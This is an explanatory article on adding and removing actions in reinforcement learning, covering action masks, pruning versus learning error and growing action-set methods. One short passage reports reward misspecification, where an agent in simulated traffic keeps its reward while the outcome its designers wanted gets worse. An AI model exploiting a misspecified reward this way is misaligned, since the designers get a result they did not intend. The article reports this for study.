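# Adding and Removing Actions During Reinforcement Learning: Effects on Exploration and Safety

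## What an agent can do: action sets in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. It is not told which action is right, so it has to try actions to find out what they lead to. Over many trials, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning for board games, video games and robot control, and more recently to train language models.

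An agent's action set, which many papers call its "action space", is the collection of actions it can choose from. Designers usually fix this set before training, but some methods start with a few actions and add more as the agent improves. Others remove actions that are inferior, dangerous or impossible in the current situation. These changes affect how fast the agent learns, how good it can become and how much damage it does while learning. They are easy to confuse with other ways of steering an agent, and telling them apart takes a little standard mathematics.

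### States, actions and values

The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

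*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a very small MDP as an illustration. The state is the agent's cell on a grid, and the action set consists of four moves: up, down, left and right. Reaching the goal cell earns +1, entering a lava cell earns −200, and every other cell earns 0.

The agent tries to maximise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The agent therefore has a mild incentive to collect rewards sooner. With γ = 0, it would maximise only the next reward.

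A policy, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Two quantities measure how good a policy is. The value V(s) is the return to expect when the agent starts in s and follows the policy from there. The value Q(s, a) is the return to expect when it first takes action a in s, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible V in every state, and its Q values, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

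Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states s′, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′ in the action set. If a designer removes the best action in one state, the value of that state falls, and the value of every state from which the agent could have reached it may fall too.

The same formalism describes today's language-model agents. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines the action set of such an agent as the union of the text it can produce and operations such as calling a search tool or moving through an environment. In this version, the agent sees only part of the state, which complicates learning but does not change what an action set is.

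### Two ways of learning from trials

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of Q for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves one estimate part of the way towards what the agent has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is a step size. Suppose that the estimate for moving up from some cell is 0.4, that the move earns 0, and that the best estimate in the cell above is 0.8. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, the target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the new estimate is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.56. Now suppose that moving to the right takes the agent into lava and ends the episode, and that the old estimate for this move is 0. The target is −200 and the new estimate is −100. This update is very informative, but the agent had to enter the lava to get it.

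The agent also needs a rule for choosing which action to try. The ε-greedy rule takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from the whole action set. With four actions and ε = 0.1, each of the three inferior actions has a probability of 0.025. An agent whose estimate for the lava step is already −100 will still take that step about 25 times in every 1,000 visits to the cell. Murphy notes that every action keeps a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions, and that a designer can lower ε towards zero over time. But the proof that Q-learning converges on the optimal values requires every pair of state and action to keep receiving updates, which in the lava grid means repeatedly stepping into the lava.

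The other approach adjusts the policy directly. A softmax policy gives each action a a numerical preference h(a) in each state and turns preferences into probabilities by exponentials: π(a) = e^h(a) / Σ e^h(b), where the sum covers all actions b. A policy gradient method then raises the preference for actions that led to high returns. In the simplest such method, REINFORCE, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the foundation of the family, an action a followed by return G changes the preferences like this:

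h(a) ← h(a) + α(G − b)(1 − π(a)), and for every other action c, h(c) ← h(c) − α(G − b)π(c)

The step size is α, and b is a baseline, often the average return, that the method subtracts from the return to reduce noise. If four actions all have preferences of 0, each has probability 0.25. Suppose the agent moves up and gets a return of 1, with α = 0.4 and b = 0. The preference for "up" rises to 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, and the other three fall to −0.1. The probability of "up" is then about 0.33, and each of the others is about 0.22.

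A softmax can also use estimated values instead of learned preferences. Murphy compares this version with ε-greedy on a choice between two actions. When the estimates are nearly equal, at 4.9 and 5.1, ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 still splits its choices 5% to 95%, while the softmax splits them 45% to 55%. When the estimates are 1 and 9, ε-greedy again gives the worse action 5%, while the softmax gives it 0.00, rounded from 1/(1 + e⁸), or about one in 3,000. Because an exponential is never zero, no finite amount of training can reduce an action's probability under a softmax policy to zero in exact arithmetic.

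### Learning about one policy from another's data

REINFORCE is an on-policy method, which means it improves a policy using data gathered by that same policy. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, learn the value of one policy from data gathered by another. Q-learning's update assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, even if exploration makes it take a different one. Off-policy data can also come from an older version of the agent or a human demonstrator.

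A well-known textbook exercise shows the difference. An agent has to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −100 per fall, and it explores with ε = 0.1. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest route, which runs right along the edge, but the agent keeps falling off because of its random moves. SARSA, a related on-policy method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, random moves included. It settles on a longer route further from the cliff and collects more reward during training. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up at the shortest route. An agent can therefore correctly estimate the values of the best policy and still behave badly while learning, which is one reason people want to remove some actions altogether.

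Many off-policy learning methods weight each piece of data by how much more likely the action was under the policy of interest than under the policy that gathered the data. If the policy of interest goes left with probability 0.75 and the data-gathering policy does so with probability 0.25, the weight is 3. If the data-gathering policy never goes left, the weight is undefined, and there are no data on going left to weight. Data collected with a small action set stay valid when the set grows, because the old actions still have the same effects, but they include no direct trials of the new actions. In *Growing Action Spaces*, Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) let the agent explore with a small set and use the same data to train value estimates for larger sets.

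### What counts as a change of the action set

Let A be the set of all actions the agent could ever have, and let A_t(s) be the available actions, the subset of A it may use in state s at time t. The policy must give probability zero to every action outside A_t(s). A change of the action set means that A_t(s) differs between two times in at least one state, while the transitions and rewards of the remaining actions stay the same. A restriction is any A_t(s) smaller than A.

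In Q-learning, the restriction has to apply to both the agent's choice of action and the maximum inside the update, and the second is easy to forget. Suppose a designer bars the step into the lava but still takes the maximum over all four moves, and every estimate started at 5. The agent never makes the barred move, so the estimate for that move stays at 5. The estimates for neighbouring cells are then updated toward 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, although the best possible reward is 1.

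Four questions distinguish most methods in this field. One is whether the method adds or removes actions. Abel and colleagues remove them, whereas Farquhar and colleagues add them through a sequence of nested action sets, A₀ ⊂ A₁ ⊂ A₂ and so on. In a simple control task, for example, the agent begins with a full push in either direction and later gets gentler pushes as well.

It also matters whether a change to the action set applies in every state or only in some. A gentler push, once added, is available in every state. In the lava grid, "right" needs to be removed only in the cell beside the lava, because it is still a good move elsewhere. Per-state restrictions are often so natural that they are easy to overlook. In a standard model of a can-collecting robot, for example, "recharge" is available when the battery is low but not when it is full. A mask is the rule that enforces such a restriction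 by giving some actions probability zero in the current state.

A designer, a human overseer or a learned rule can decide which actions are available to the agent. Farquhar and colleagues set a schedule in advance, which works if the designer knows which actions make a sensible start. Abel and colleagues have a human overseer decide during training, when the overseer can see which states the agent actually reaches. This requires less foresight but much more labour, so much that their own experiments replace the overseer with a program written by someone who knows the task. A learned rule avoids both requirements but needs data, and if the action in question is dangerous, collecting that data may involve causing harm.

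Finally, the effect of a change to the action set depends on whether the change is permanent. A restriction that ends on schedule leaves the agent with a weaker set of actions for a while, but a permanent one can limit how well the agent will ever perform if every optimal policy uses the missing action.

### Penalties, easier tasks and small probabilities

Abel and colleagues describe a program that sits between the agent and the environment and can alter the states the agent observes, the rewards it receives, or the actions that reach the environment. This description helps distinguish action removal from related methods, because only removal works on the actions.

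A reward penalty, such as the −200 for lava, takes effect after the agent has tried the action, as the Q-learning example showed. Even a fully trained agent may take a penalized action. If a shortcut saves 8 units of reward and incurs 5 in penalties, the best policy takes the shortcut. Some reward adjustments, such as potential-based shaping, are designed in a way that cannot forbid any action. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number φ(s) to each state and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to every reward. This can speed up learning, and it provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

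A curriculum of easier tasks changes the environment. The agent might practise on a grid without lava, or start each episode near the goal, with all four moves always available. Farquhar and colleagues describe their growing action sets as a curriculum internal to the agent, for cases where nobody can make the environment easier. Training in simulation also changes the environment, not the agent's actions. Falling into simulated lava hurts nobody, but an agent later moved to the real world can still step into real lava.

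The cases can overlap. When the agent in the lava grid picks the forbidden move, Abel and colleagues' program sends nothing to the environment, reports that the agent is still in the same cell, and penalizes it with a reward of −200 or lower. The action can no longer affect the environment, but the agent can still choose it and gets no signal that a human stepped in. This is blocking, which means stopping a chosen action before it reaches the environment.

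A soft restriction makes an action unlikely but still possible. If training has reduced an action's probability to one in a million per step, the agent will take it about ten times over ten million steps. The chance that it never does so is e⁻¹⁰, roughly one in 22,000. If the action is removed instead, the agent never takes it, provided that the code enforcing the removal works, though a remaining action may still have the same effect.

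Whether this matters depends on the action. If the action only wastes a step, taking it ten times in ten million steps is negligible. But a catastrophic action is one so harmful that the agent must not take it even once, including during training. In a softmax policy with two actions, a probability of one in a million corresponds to a gap of about 13.8 between their preferences. Keeping the chance of even one occurrence in ten million steps below 1% requires a probability of about one in a billion, which corresponds to a gap of 20.7. Longer runs require a wider gap.

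## What a smaller action set gains and what it loses

An agent that can use only some of the actions available for a task has less to learn than an agent that can use all of them, but it may be unable to do something the task rewards. Its total loss is exactly the sum of the loss from missing actions and the loss from imperfect learning.

### Why the best possible score cannot fall

Call the full action set A and the smaller one B, where every action in B is also in A. The transitions, rewards and discount factor are the same for both. Now take any policy that picks only from B. An agent with the full set can follow this policy too, by giving all the other actions probability zero, and it then gets the same value in every state. The policies available with A therefore include every policy available with B, and the best of a larger collection cannot be worse than the best of a part of it:

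V*_B(s) ≤ V*_A(s) for every state s

Farquhar and colleagues apply this result to their nested action sets, where an agent that gains actions can always fall back on a policy from a smaller set. The two values, V*_A(s) and V*_B(s), are equal in every state if some optimal policy never uses the missing actions. Otherwise they differ in at least one state, and the difference, V*_A(s) − V*_B(s), is the pruning error.

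In an invented example, a character in a shooting game can turn left but not right. It can still face in any direction, but some turns take longer. If it turns 9 degrees per step and its target is 90 degrees to the right, turning right would take 10 steps and turning left takes 30. With a reward of 1 for facing the target and γ = 0.99, the value is 0.90 with the right turn available and 0.74 without it. Removing the right turn therefore lowers the value by about 0.16, while removing both turns would lower it by the full 0.90.

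### Pruning error and learning error

Agents rarely find the best policy, so the optimal value is only part of the story. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, split an agent's total loss in two. If π is the policy that the agent has learned with the smaller set, then in the starting state:

V*_A − V^π = (V*_A − V*_B) + (V*_B − V^π)

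The first bracket is the pruning error. The second is the learning error, the gap between the learned policy and the best one possible with the allowed actions. The paper's lemma averages both errors over many tasks because the paper is about language models, which have to handle more than one.

The proof adds and subtracts V*_B, and it requires the policy to pick only from B, so that the policy's value is the same in the full and restricted problems. A soft restriction does not meet this condition. If the best score with B is 92 and a policy that occasionally uses a removed action scores 95, the second bracket is 92 − 95 = −3, which is not meaningful as an error.

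The following numbers are also invented. The best possible score is 100 with the full set and 92 with the small one.

| | Full set, early | Small set, early | Full set, late | Small set, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached | 70 | 90 | 98 | 92 |
| Pruning error | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Learning error | 30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total loss | 30 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

A restriction helps as long as it reduces the learning error by more than the pruning error it adds. Early in training, the restriction here reduces the learning error by 28 points and adds 8 points of pruning error. Later it reduces the learning error by only 2 points, while the pruning error stays at 8 however long training continues.

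Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in two simple control tasks, one of which was to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 1 for failing to reach it within 500 steps, and a small penalty for each push. Agents with only coarse pushes learned to reach the goal but kept wasting effort. Agents that started with the finest set of pushes almost never reached it and learned to save effort instead. The number of actions may not fully explain this, because the finer sets also contained gentler pushes, which move the car less when chosen at random.

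### Why large action sets slow learning

Random search gets much harder as the action set grows. Suppose a task gives a reward only after ten correct actions in a row, and only one action is correct at each step. An agent that picks at random between two actions succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. With eight actions, the probability is (1/8)¹⁰, about 1 in a billion.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that cleverer exploration does not help in the worst case. For any algorithm, there is a task without randomness, with T steps and A actions at each step, in which the algorithm needs at least T(⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ − 1) training steps to have an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For T = 10, that is 5,110 training steps with two actions and about 5.4 billion with eight.

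Most benchmark tasks are much easier than this. Laidlaw and colleagues examined 155 of them, mostly from video games, and calculated what each action would be worth if the agent played randomly from then on. In 104 of the tasks, always taking the action with the highest such value was optimal. PPO, a popular policy gradient method, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. The random-search argument for removing actions is therefore strong when partial progress earns no reward, but much weaker when random play already provides useful information.

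An agent also needs separate evidence about each action. If the reward for an action varies with a standard deviation of 1, it takes 100 trials to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.1. That makes 500 trials for five actions and 3,700 for 37. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021), Li, Cai and colleagues show that the same proportionality holds for Q-learning over many steps. If the agent keeps its estimates in a table and wants all of them to be within ε of the truth, the number of samples it needs grows as

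|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Doubling the actions doubles the samples. A neural network can do better than a table if the actions resemble each other, because what it learns about a 10-degree turn also tells it something about a 20-degree turn.

With only one action, the power of 1 − γ in this formula drops from four to three, a factor of 100 when γ = 0.99. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to overestimation, a bias that appears once Q-learning takes a maximum over more than one action.

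Suppose every action in a state is worth 0, and each estimate contains independent noise from a standard normal distribution. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one usually has large positive noise. It averages 0.56 with 2 actions, 1.54 with 10 and 2.51 with 100. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports a simulation of this set-up in which this upward bias also grows with the number of actions. How fast the bias grows depends on the noise. If the errors are uniform between −1 and 1, the bias with m actions is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which gives 0.33, 0.82 and 0.98 for 2, 10 and 100 actions. It levels off because no error can exceed 1.

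Q-learning then passes the inflated values back to earlier states. Overestimating every action by the same amount would be harmless, since the actions would keep their ranking. But rarely tried actions tend to have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to look best by mistake.

Double Q-learning partly corrects the overestimation while keeping all the actions. It maintains two sets of estimates from separate data, picks the best action according to one set and takes its value from the other. In the example with normal noise, this value averages 0 however many actions there are. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in Double DQN, which uses an older copy of the network for the second set of estimates. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out in *Deep Double Q-learning* that a network and its older copy make similar errors, so some overestimation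 remains. They trained two sets of estimates instead, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

Overestimation is harder to correct when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, because it cannot try an action and find out that its estimate was too high. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) reduced the 26,880 possible combinations of six ventilator settings to the 1,870 that occurred in its clinical data. This was meant to limit overestimation and to improve safety, since clinicians avoid dangerous combinations, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen. But the same combinations are available for every patient, so the agent can still choose one that was right for one patient but could harm another.

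### When extra actions do harm

The first result means that more actions cannot hurt if the agent finds the best policy, the reward measures what the designer wants, and nobody else changes their behaviour in response, but each of these conditions can fail.

With limited training, an agent may not find the best policy. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Carvell, De Ath and colleagues trained agents to guide two simulated aircraft. One agent had five actions: do nothing, or turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right. The other had 37, with turns of up to 90 degrees. On a simple navigation task, both reached about the same reward, but the agent with five actions reached it sooner. The researchers then added collision avoidance and trained each agent for more than 30 million steps, or about 60 hours. In 100 test episodes,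 the agent with five actions let the aircraft get closer than the required 5 nautical miles once, and the agent with 37 did so nine times.

During the tests, a program merged the first agent's repeated 10-degree turns into single larger instructions, so the agent could in effect order a 70-degree turn at once. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the set's size, and the result supports training with few actions more than using few actions after training.

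A smaller experiment in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) gave a more mixed result. Its agent chooses how much to bet at each step of a statistical test, where winnings count as evidence against a hypothesis. The researchers trained versions with three and nine bet sizes for three hours each on the same amount of data. The nine-size version was more likely to reject the hypothesis early, but slightly less likely to have rejected it by the deadline. They suspect that it had not trained enough, which a longer run could check.

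Extra actions can also make it harder to do a task well while staying within a safety limit. The *HASARD* benchmark (2025), a set of safety tests based on the video game Doom, includes an agent that must keep harm below a fixed limit. With the game's full controls, the agent stayed within the limit but earned much less reward than with simplified controls. The full controls in theory allow a better solution to every task, so the lost reward reflects a learning error.

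The proof covers only the reward the agent receives. If that reward is wrong, the agent may find the best policy for it and still do worse by the designer's standards. In simulated traffic, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave an agent increasingly precise control of cars. Its reward stayed roughly constant, but the outcome they wanted got worse (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022).

The result can fail when there are other players, even if everyone optimises perfectly. Suppose two players each have a single action, "cooperate", and each gets a reward of 3. Adding a second action, "defect", for both players turns this into the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, and if both defect, each gets 1. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does, so two players who each maximise their own reward will both defect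 and get 1 instead of 3. The proof does not apply because it assumes that the old actions keep their old effects. Either player can still cooperate, but would now get 0 because the other player defects.

### Restrictions that people design by hand

People often choose a smaller action set by intuition. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "action space shaping" for changes to an action set meant to make learning easier. Designers may remove actions, replace a continuous control such as mouse movement with a few fixed options, or turn combinations of buttons into a single list of choices. All the top entrants in the Doom and Minecraft competitions reviewed in the paper made some of these changes, but their action sets differed in size. Doom has 38 buttons and five continuous controls, which the winner of one competition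 track reduced to 6 actions and the winner of another to 256.

Kanervisto and colleagues then tested such changes in several games. In Obstacle Tower, a platform game with randomly generated levels, every agent that could move backward learned more slowly than those that could not. An agent that explores at random keeps undoing its own steps if it can move both forward and backward. In StarCraft II, removing unnecessary actions helped in two small tasks about building an economy and producing soldiers, where even an untrained agent did better with fewer actions. Removing them made no difference in a navigation task and a combat task.

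In Doom, by contrast, larger action sets led to better results in the harder scenarios, where the agent had to survive in a maze or fight enemies. The smallest set let the agent move forward, turn left and, where necessary, attack, so it had the same handicap as the character in the invented example. Larger sets added a right turn, then backward movement, then sidesteps.

Across six Atari games, agents showed no clear difference in performance on average between having only the necessary actions and having all 18. In the racing game Enduro, agents did better with all 18, even though the extra actions only duplicated the effects of others. The best possible score was the same with either set, so the difference must have come from learning. One possible reason is that duplicate actions change how often a random choice produces each effect.

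More recent comparisons also suggest that the outcome depends on which actions the designer removes. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) reports that agents balancing a pole on a moving cart earned almost as much reward with small, carefully chosen action sets as with the full set, and took less time to train. In *Where to Intervene* (2025), agents with a selected set of actions outperformed agents with the full set at every network size tested. An undersized network would therefore not explain the gap, which the researchers attribute to redundant actions.

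Removing too many actions can hurt performance. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents that try to keep a simulated electricity grid running. The agent with the smallest set, about 5% of the available actions, kept the grid running for only half the time steps. A milder cut that removed the less robust actions lowered performance only slightly.

The type of action also matters, not just the number. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of commanding the same robot arm, each with the same number of controls, and found that setting the speed of each joint worked best.

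Kanervisto and colleagues advise designers to start with only the necessary actions and, if the agent learns, to add back others that might improve its performance. This limits the learning error at first and the pruning error later, but it requires someone to know before training which actions are necessary.

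## Starting with few actions and adding more on a schedule

Kanervisto and colleagues advise starting with the necessary actions and adding others later. The designer then has to decide when to add them, and the agent has to keep what it learned from the smaller set, or it loses the benefit of starting small. Farquhar and colleagues' method mainly addresses how the agent carries over that learning. Later researchers have replaced the method's schedule or extended the idea to robots with dozens of joints. These researchers all assume that the designer knows the full set of actions in advance, which makes the problem easier than when new actions arrive unplanned.

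### One value function per level

In the nested sets A₀ ⊂ A₁ ⊂ A₂, the designer assigns each action in a larger set a parent in the next smaller set. For example, if a car can push itself left or right, the parent of a half push right is the full push right. An action already in the smaller set is its own parent.

The agent then learns a separate Q function for each level at the same time. Q₀ estimates an action's value to an agent that will only ever have the actions in A₀, and Q₁ estimates its value to an agent that has A₁. The two can differ for the same action in the same state, since an agent with more actions may do better afterwards.

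At the start of each episode, the agent samples a level and uses only that level's actions until the episode ends. It uses the resulting data to update the Q functions of that level and every level above it. Q-learning can do this because it is off-policy.

Data collected at a higher level are not used to train lower levels. Half pushes may take the car into states it could never reach with full pushes alone, and Farquhar and colleagues did not want Q₀ to have to fit values for those states. For the same reason, the agent draws its level once per episode rather than at every step.

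The reused data contain no trials of the new actions, so the agent needs a first guess at their value. It takes the parent's value and adds a learned correction, Δ, which starts close to zero:

Q₁(s, a) = Q₀(s, parent(a)) + Δ₀(s, a)

Q₂ builds on Q₁ in the same way. Suppose a full push to the right is worth 0.6 in some state. Before the agent has tried a half push to the right, its estimate for that action is also about 0.6. If the agent then learns from trials that the half push is worth 0.7, the correction grows to 0.1.

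The researchers considered forcing the correction to be positive, since the optimal value cannot fall when the action set grows, but found this unnecessary. It could even be wrong for a new action, because a half push is worth less than its parent action when the car needs all its power. They also tried taking each update's maximum over the estimates of all lower levels, but learning was no faster, perhaps because this adds to Q-learning's overestimation.

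For each episode, the agent randomly draws one of the two whole-number levels on either side of a mixing parameter α, with the nearer level more likely. When α is 0.4, the agent draws level 0 with probability 0.6 and level 1 with probability 0.4. When α is 1.3, it draws level 1 with probability 0.7 and level 2 with probability 0.3. As α increases, new actions become available in a few episodes at first and eventually in all of them.

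In the control tasks, α stays at 0 for the first 25,000 steps, while ε falls from 1.0 to 0.1. The action set therefore starts to grow only once most of the agent's moves are no longer random. After that, α rises by 1 every 25,000 steps.

### Results in control tasks and StarCraft battles

The control tasks were Mountain Car, the hill climb described earlier, and Acrobot, in which a two-jointed pendulum has to swing itself up. Each new level kept every existing push and added one in the same direction with half the force, which doubled the number of actions. Agents with only coarse pushes wasted effort, and agents with the finest set almost never reached the goal, even when ε fell at a quarter of the speed. Agents whose action sets grew found the goal early with coarse pushes, then moved to a slower route that used less force. These results are averages over 10 training runs.

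A harder test used battles in the video game StarCraft, with 50 to 100 units on each side. Each unit has 17 actions: it can move in eight directions, attack in eight directions or stand still. An army of 80 units that act independently has 17⁸⁰ joint actions, or about 10⁹⁸. The enemy holds its position until a unit comes within range, so the army has to find the enemy before it can earn any reward.

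Here Farquhar and colleagues restricted how units could be coordinated, without changing the actions available to each unit. At level 0, the whole army takes the same action, so there are 17 choices. At level 1, a clustering algorithm splits the army into two groups by position, and each group takes its own action, which gives 17², or 289, combinations. Level 2 splits each group again, which gives 17⁴, or 83,521. Each level includes all the choices from the level before, because two groups can choose the same action and behave as one. When a group splits, the estimated value of the whole group attacking to the left becomes the first estimate for each half doing so.

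The researchers ran five kinds of battle, five times each. Agents that always moved the army as one group learned quickly but stopped improving at a fairly low win rate, because units moving as one block cannot position themselves well. Agents that had four groups from the start struggled to explore, especially when the enemy had more units. Agents that grew from one group to four did better than both in every kind of battle. They learned to form a wall or a curve around the enemy and to bring the groups into range together.

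The researchers then removed parts of the method. When each Q function learned only from episodes at its own level, results were slightly worse in some battles and considerably worse in others. Results were worst when they dropped the parent's value and let each level estimate its actions separately. So a good part of the benefit comes from what the agent carries over between levels, and a schedule alone would probably have achieved less.

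Adding a fourth level, with up to eight groups, slightly lowered the final win rate. The monotonicity result implies that the best possible score cannot have fallen, so the drop is a learning error. The researchers suspect that the groups had become too small for their network's spatial resolution. As units died, it was also more common to have fewer units than groups, which left some groups empty.

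### Blending two policies

The method above depends on Q-learning's ability to use data from other policies. A year earlier, Czarnecki, Jayakumar and colleagues (2018), in *Mix & Match*, had grown action sets with a policy gradient method. They trained two policies together, π₁ with a small set and π₂ with a large one, and the agent acted on a blend of the two:

π(a|s) = (1 − α) π₁(a|s) + α π₂(a|s)

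The agent nearly always follows the small-set policy when α is near 0, and when α is 1 it follows only the large-set policy, which is the one the researchers ultimately want.

Blending alone does not transfer knowledge from π₁ to π₂. The researchers therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two policies, weighted by 1 − α, so that π₂ first learns to imitate π₁ and can depart from it more freely as α rises. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

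The small-set policy never uses the new actions, so imitating it means avoiding them. Czarnecki and colleagues tested a version that compared the policies only on the actions they share, and it did no better than the original. Their large-set policy chose each control, such as turning, moving or shooting, separately, so it could learn a lot about new combinations from old ones. They expect this change to matter more for a policy that treats every combination as a separate action.

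The test environment was DeepMind Lab, a collection of tasks in three-dimensional mazes and arenas seen from the agent's viewpoint. Its controls allow about 4 × 10¹³ combinations, and researchers usually pick between 9 and 23 of them by hand. The small set had 9 actions and the large set had 756. Agents with 9 actions learned faster but ended with lower scores than agents with 756. The blended agents learned fast and then outperformed the agents that had the large set throughout. In the run for which the paper plots α over time, the agent switched fully to the large set early in training.

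Because α begins slightly above zero, the blend is only a soft restriction and would not keep an agent away from a catastrophic action.

Farquhar and colleagues built a version of the blending method for StarCraft, with three policies. In the easiest battle, it learned faster than their own method and reached the same level of performance, but it did worse in the other four. The comparison is slightly unfair to the blending method because they left out its automatic tuning of α, which would have needed much more computing power.

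Gradually expanding something other than the action set can also help. Czarnecki and colleagues used the same blend to move from a network without memory to one with memory, and final scores rose by 20%. *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019) kept every legal placement available in Tetris but restricted the kind of policy the agent could learn. The agent first learned only whether each feature of the board, such as the number of holes, was good or bad. A fixed schedule then let it give the features increasingly unequal weights. It learned faster than every competitor that did not know in advance which features were good. Some of the benefit of a growing action set may therefore come from learning a simple policy first, which is also possible without restricting actions.

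### From coarse to fine control

Growing action sets suit robots because every motor command is a number, so the designer can offer a few values first and add more later. This becomes difficult with many motors. The method used in Farquhar and colleagues' control experiments needed a separate output for each joint action, and nine values for each of 38 controls give 9³⁸ joint actions, or about 2 × 10³⁶.

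*Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by estimating a value for each control separately and averaging them. The network then needs only 9 × 38 = 342 outputs, and the agent finds the best joint action by separately picking the best value for each control. All 342 outputs exist from the start, but a mask restricts each control to two values at first, full force in either direction, and later to three, five and nine. The mask applies to both the agent's choices and the maximum in the Q-learning update, as any restriction in Q-learning must.

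The experiments used simulated bodies, including a humanoid, with a penalty on the square of each command. Without this penalty, an agent that only applies full force in one direction or the other can often do as well as any other, so finer control brings no extra reward. Real robots wear out faster under such jerky commands, and the penalty represents this wear. Agents that gained actions during training reached higher final scores than agents with two values per control, and they explored better than agents with nine values from the start. On several tasks, they also did better than two leading methods for continuous control, most clearly with the humanoid. Each result is an average over only four runs.

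Averaging separate values cannot represent a case in which the best command for one joint depends on what another joint does. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević, 2024) illustrates this with a small game for two cooperating players. Agents that added up separate values ended up with a reward of 5, while agents that estimated the value of both players' actions together found the best reward, 11.

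Tavakoli and colleagues also address another limit of the earlier methods. A network with one output per action can go from 9 values to 65, but it can't cover a continuous range, which would need infinitely many outputs. They instead feed both the state and an action into the network, which returns a single estimate of that action's value. The agent samples many candidate actions, some from learned guesses about where the best action lies, and keeps the one with the highest estimate. This design does not depend on the number of actions. In a preliminary experiment, agents started with three values per control (full force either way, or none) and later switched to the full continuous range with the same network. The experiment is evidence that the switch is possible, but the researchers leave a proper study of its benefits to future work.

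Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPO*, start with a continuous range and widen it smoothly. Their robots have four or six legs, and each action is a torque, the turning force at a joint. If the policy's output is a, the joint receives

β tanh(a/β)

where the limit β rises over training to the most the motor may do. The function leaves small outputs almost unchanged and squeezes large ones below β. An output of 1 becomes 0.99 when β is 5. An output of 10 becomes 4.8 when β is 5, and 9.2 when β is 20.

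The paper gives a mathematical reason to start small. In a policy gradient method, each update is a noisy estimate of the best direction, and the paper derives an upper limit on the variance of that noise. The limit grows with β², so halving the range cuts it to a quarter. But lowering the limit does not guarantee that the noise itself falls. The derivation also assumes that a never exceeds half of β. At a = β/2 the function reduces the command by less than 8%, so the theory covers only cases where the restriction hardly affects the robot. The experiments are better evidence. Policies trained with the growing range performed better, and some worked on real robots after training only in simulation.

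### When to widen

A fixed schedule is the simplest choice. Farquhar and colleagues report that their linear schedule needed little tuning. Czarnecki and colleagues object that a handmade schedule has to be tailored to each problem and can miss better solutions in which the agent goes back to the small set for a while. In their experiment with memory, α followed this pattern on one task, rising quickly, falling back to about 0.5 halfway through training and then rising again.

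The alternative was population-based training. Ten copies of the agent train in parallel, each with its own α. Every 300 episodes, a copy compares its recent scores with those of another copy picked at random, and if the other's scores are significantly better, it replaces its own network and settings with the other's. From time to time, a copy also raises or lowers its α by 0.05. Values of α that lead to good scores therefore spread through the population.

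The two groups disagree about whether population-based training finds good schedules. Czarnecki and colleagues want α to maximise lasting improvement, and they rejected tuning it by gradients because that favours immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues object to population-based training for the same reason, since it selects copies of the agent by their recent scores. A new set of actions usually lowers the score at first, while the agent learns to use them, so tuning based on recent scores may well add actions too late. Neither paper compares the two kinds of schedule directly.

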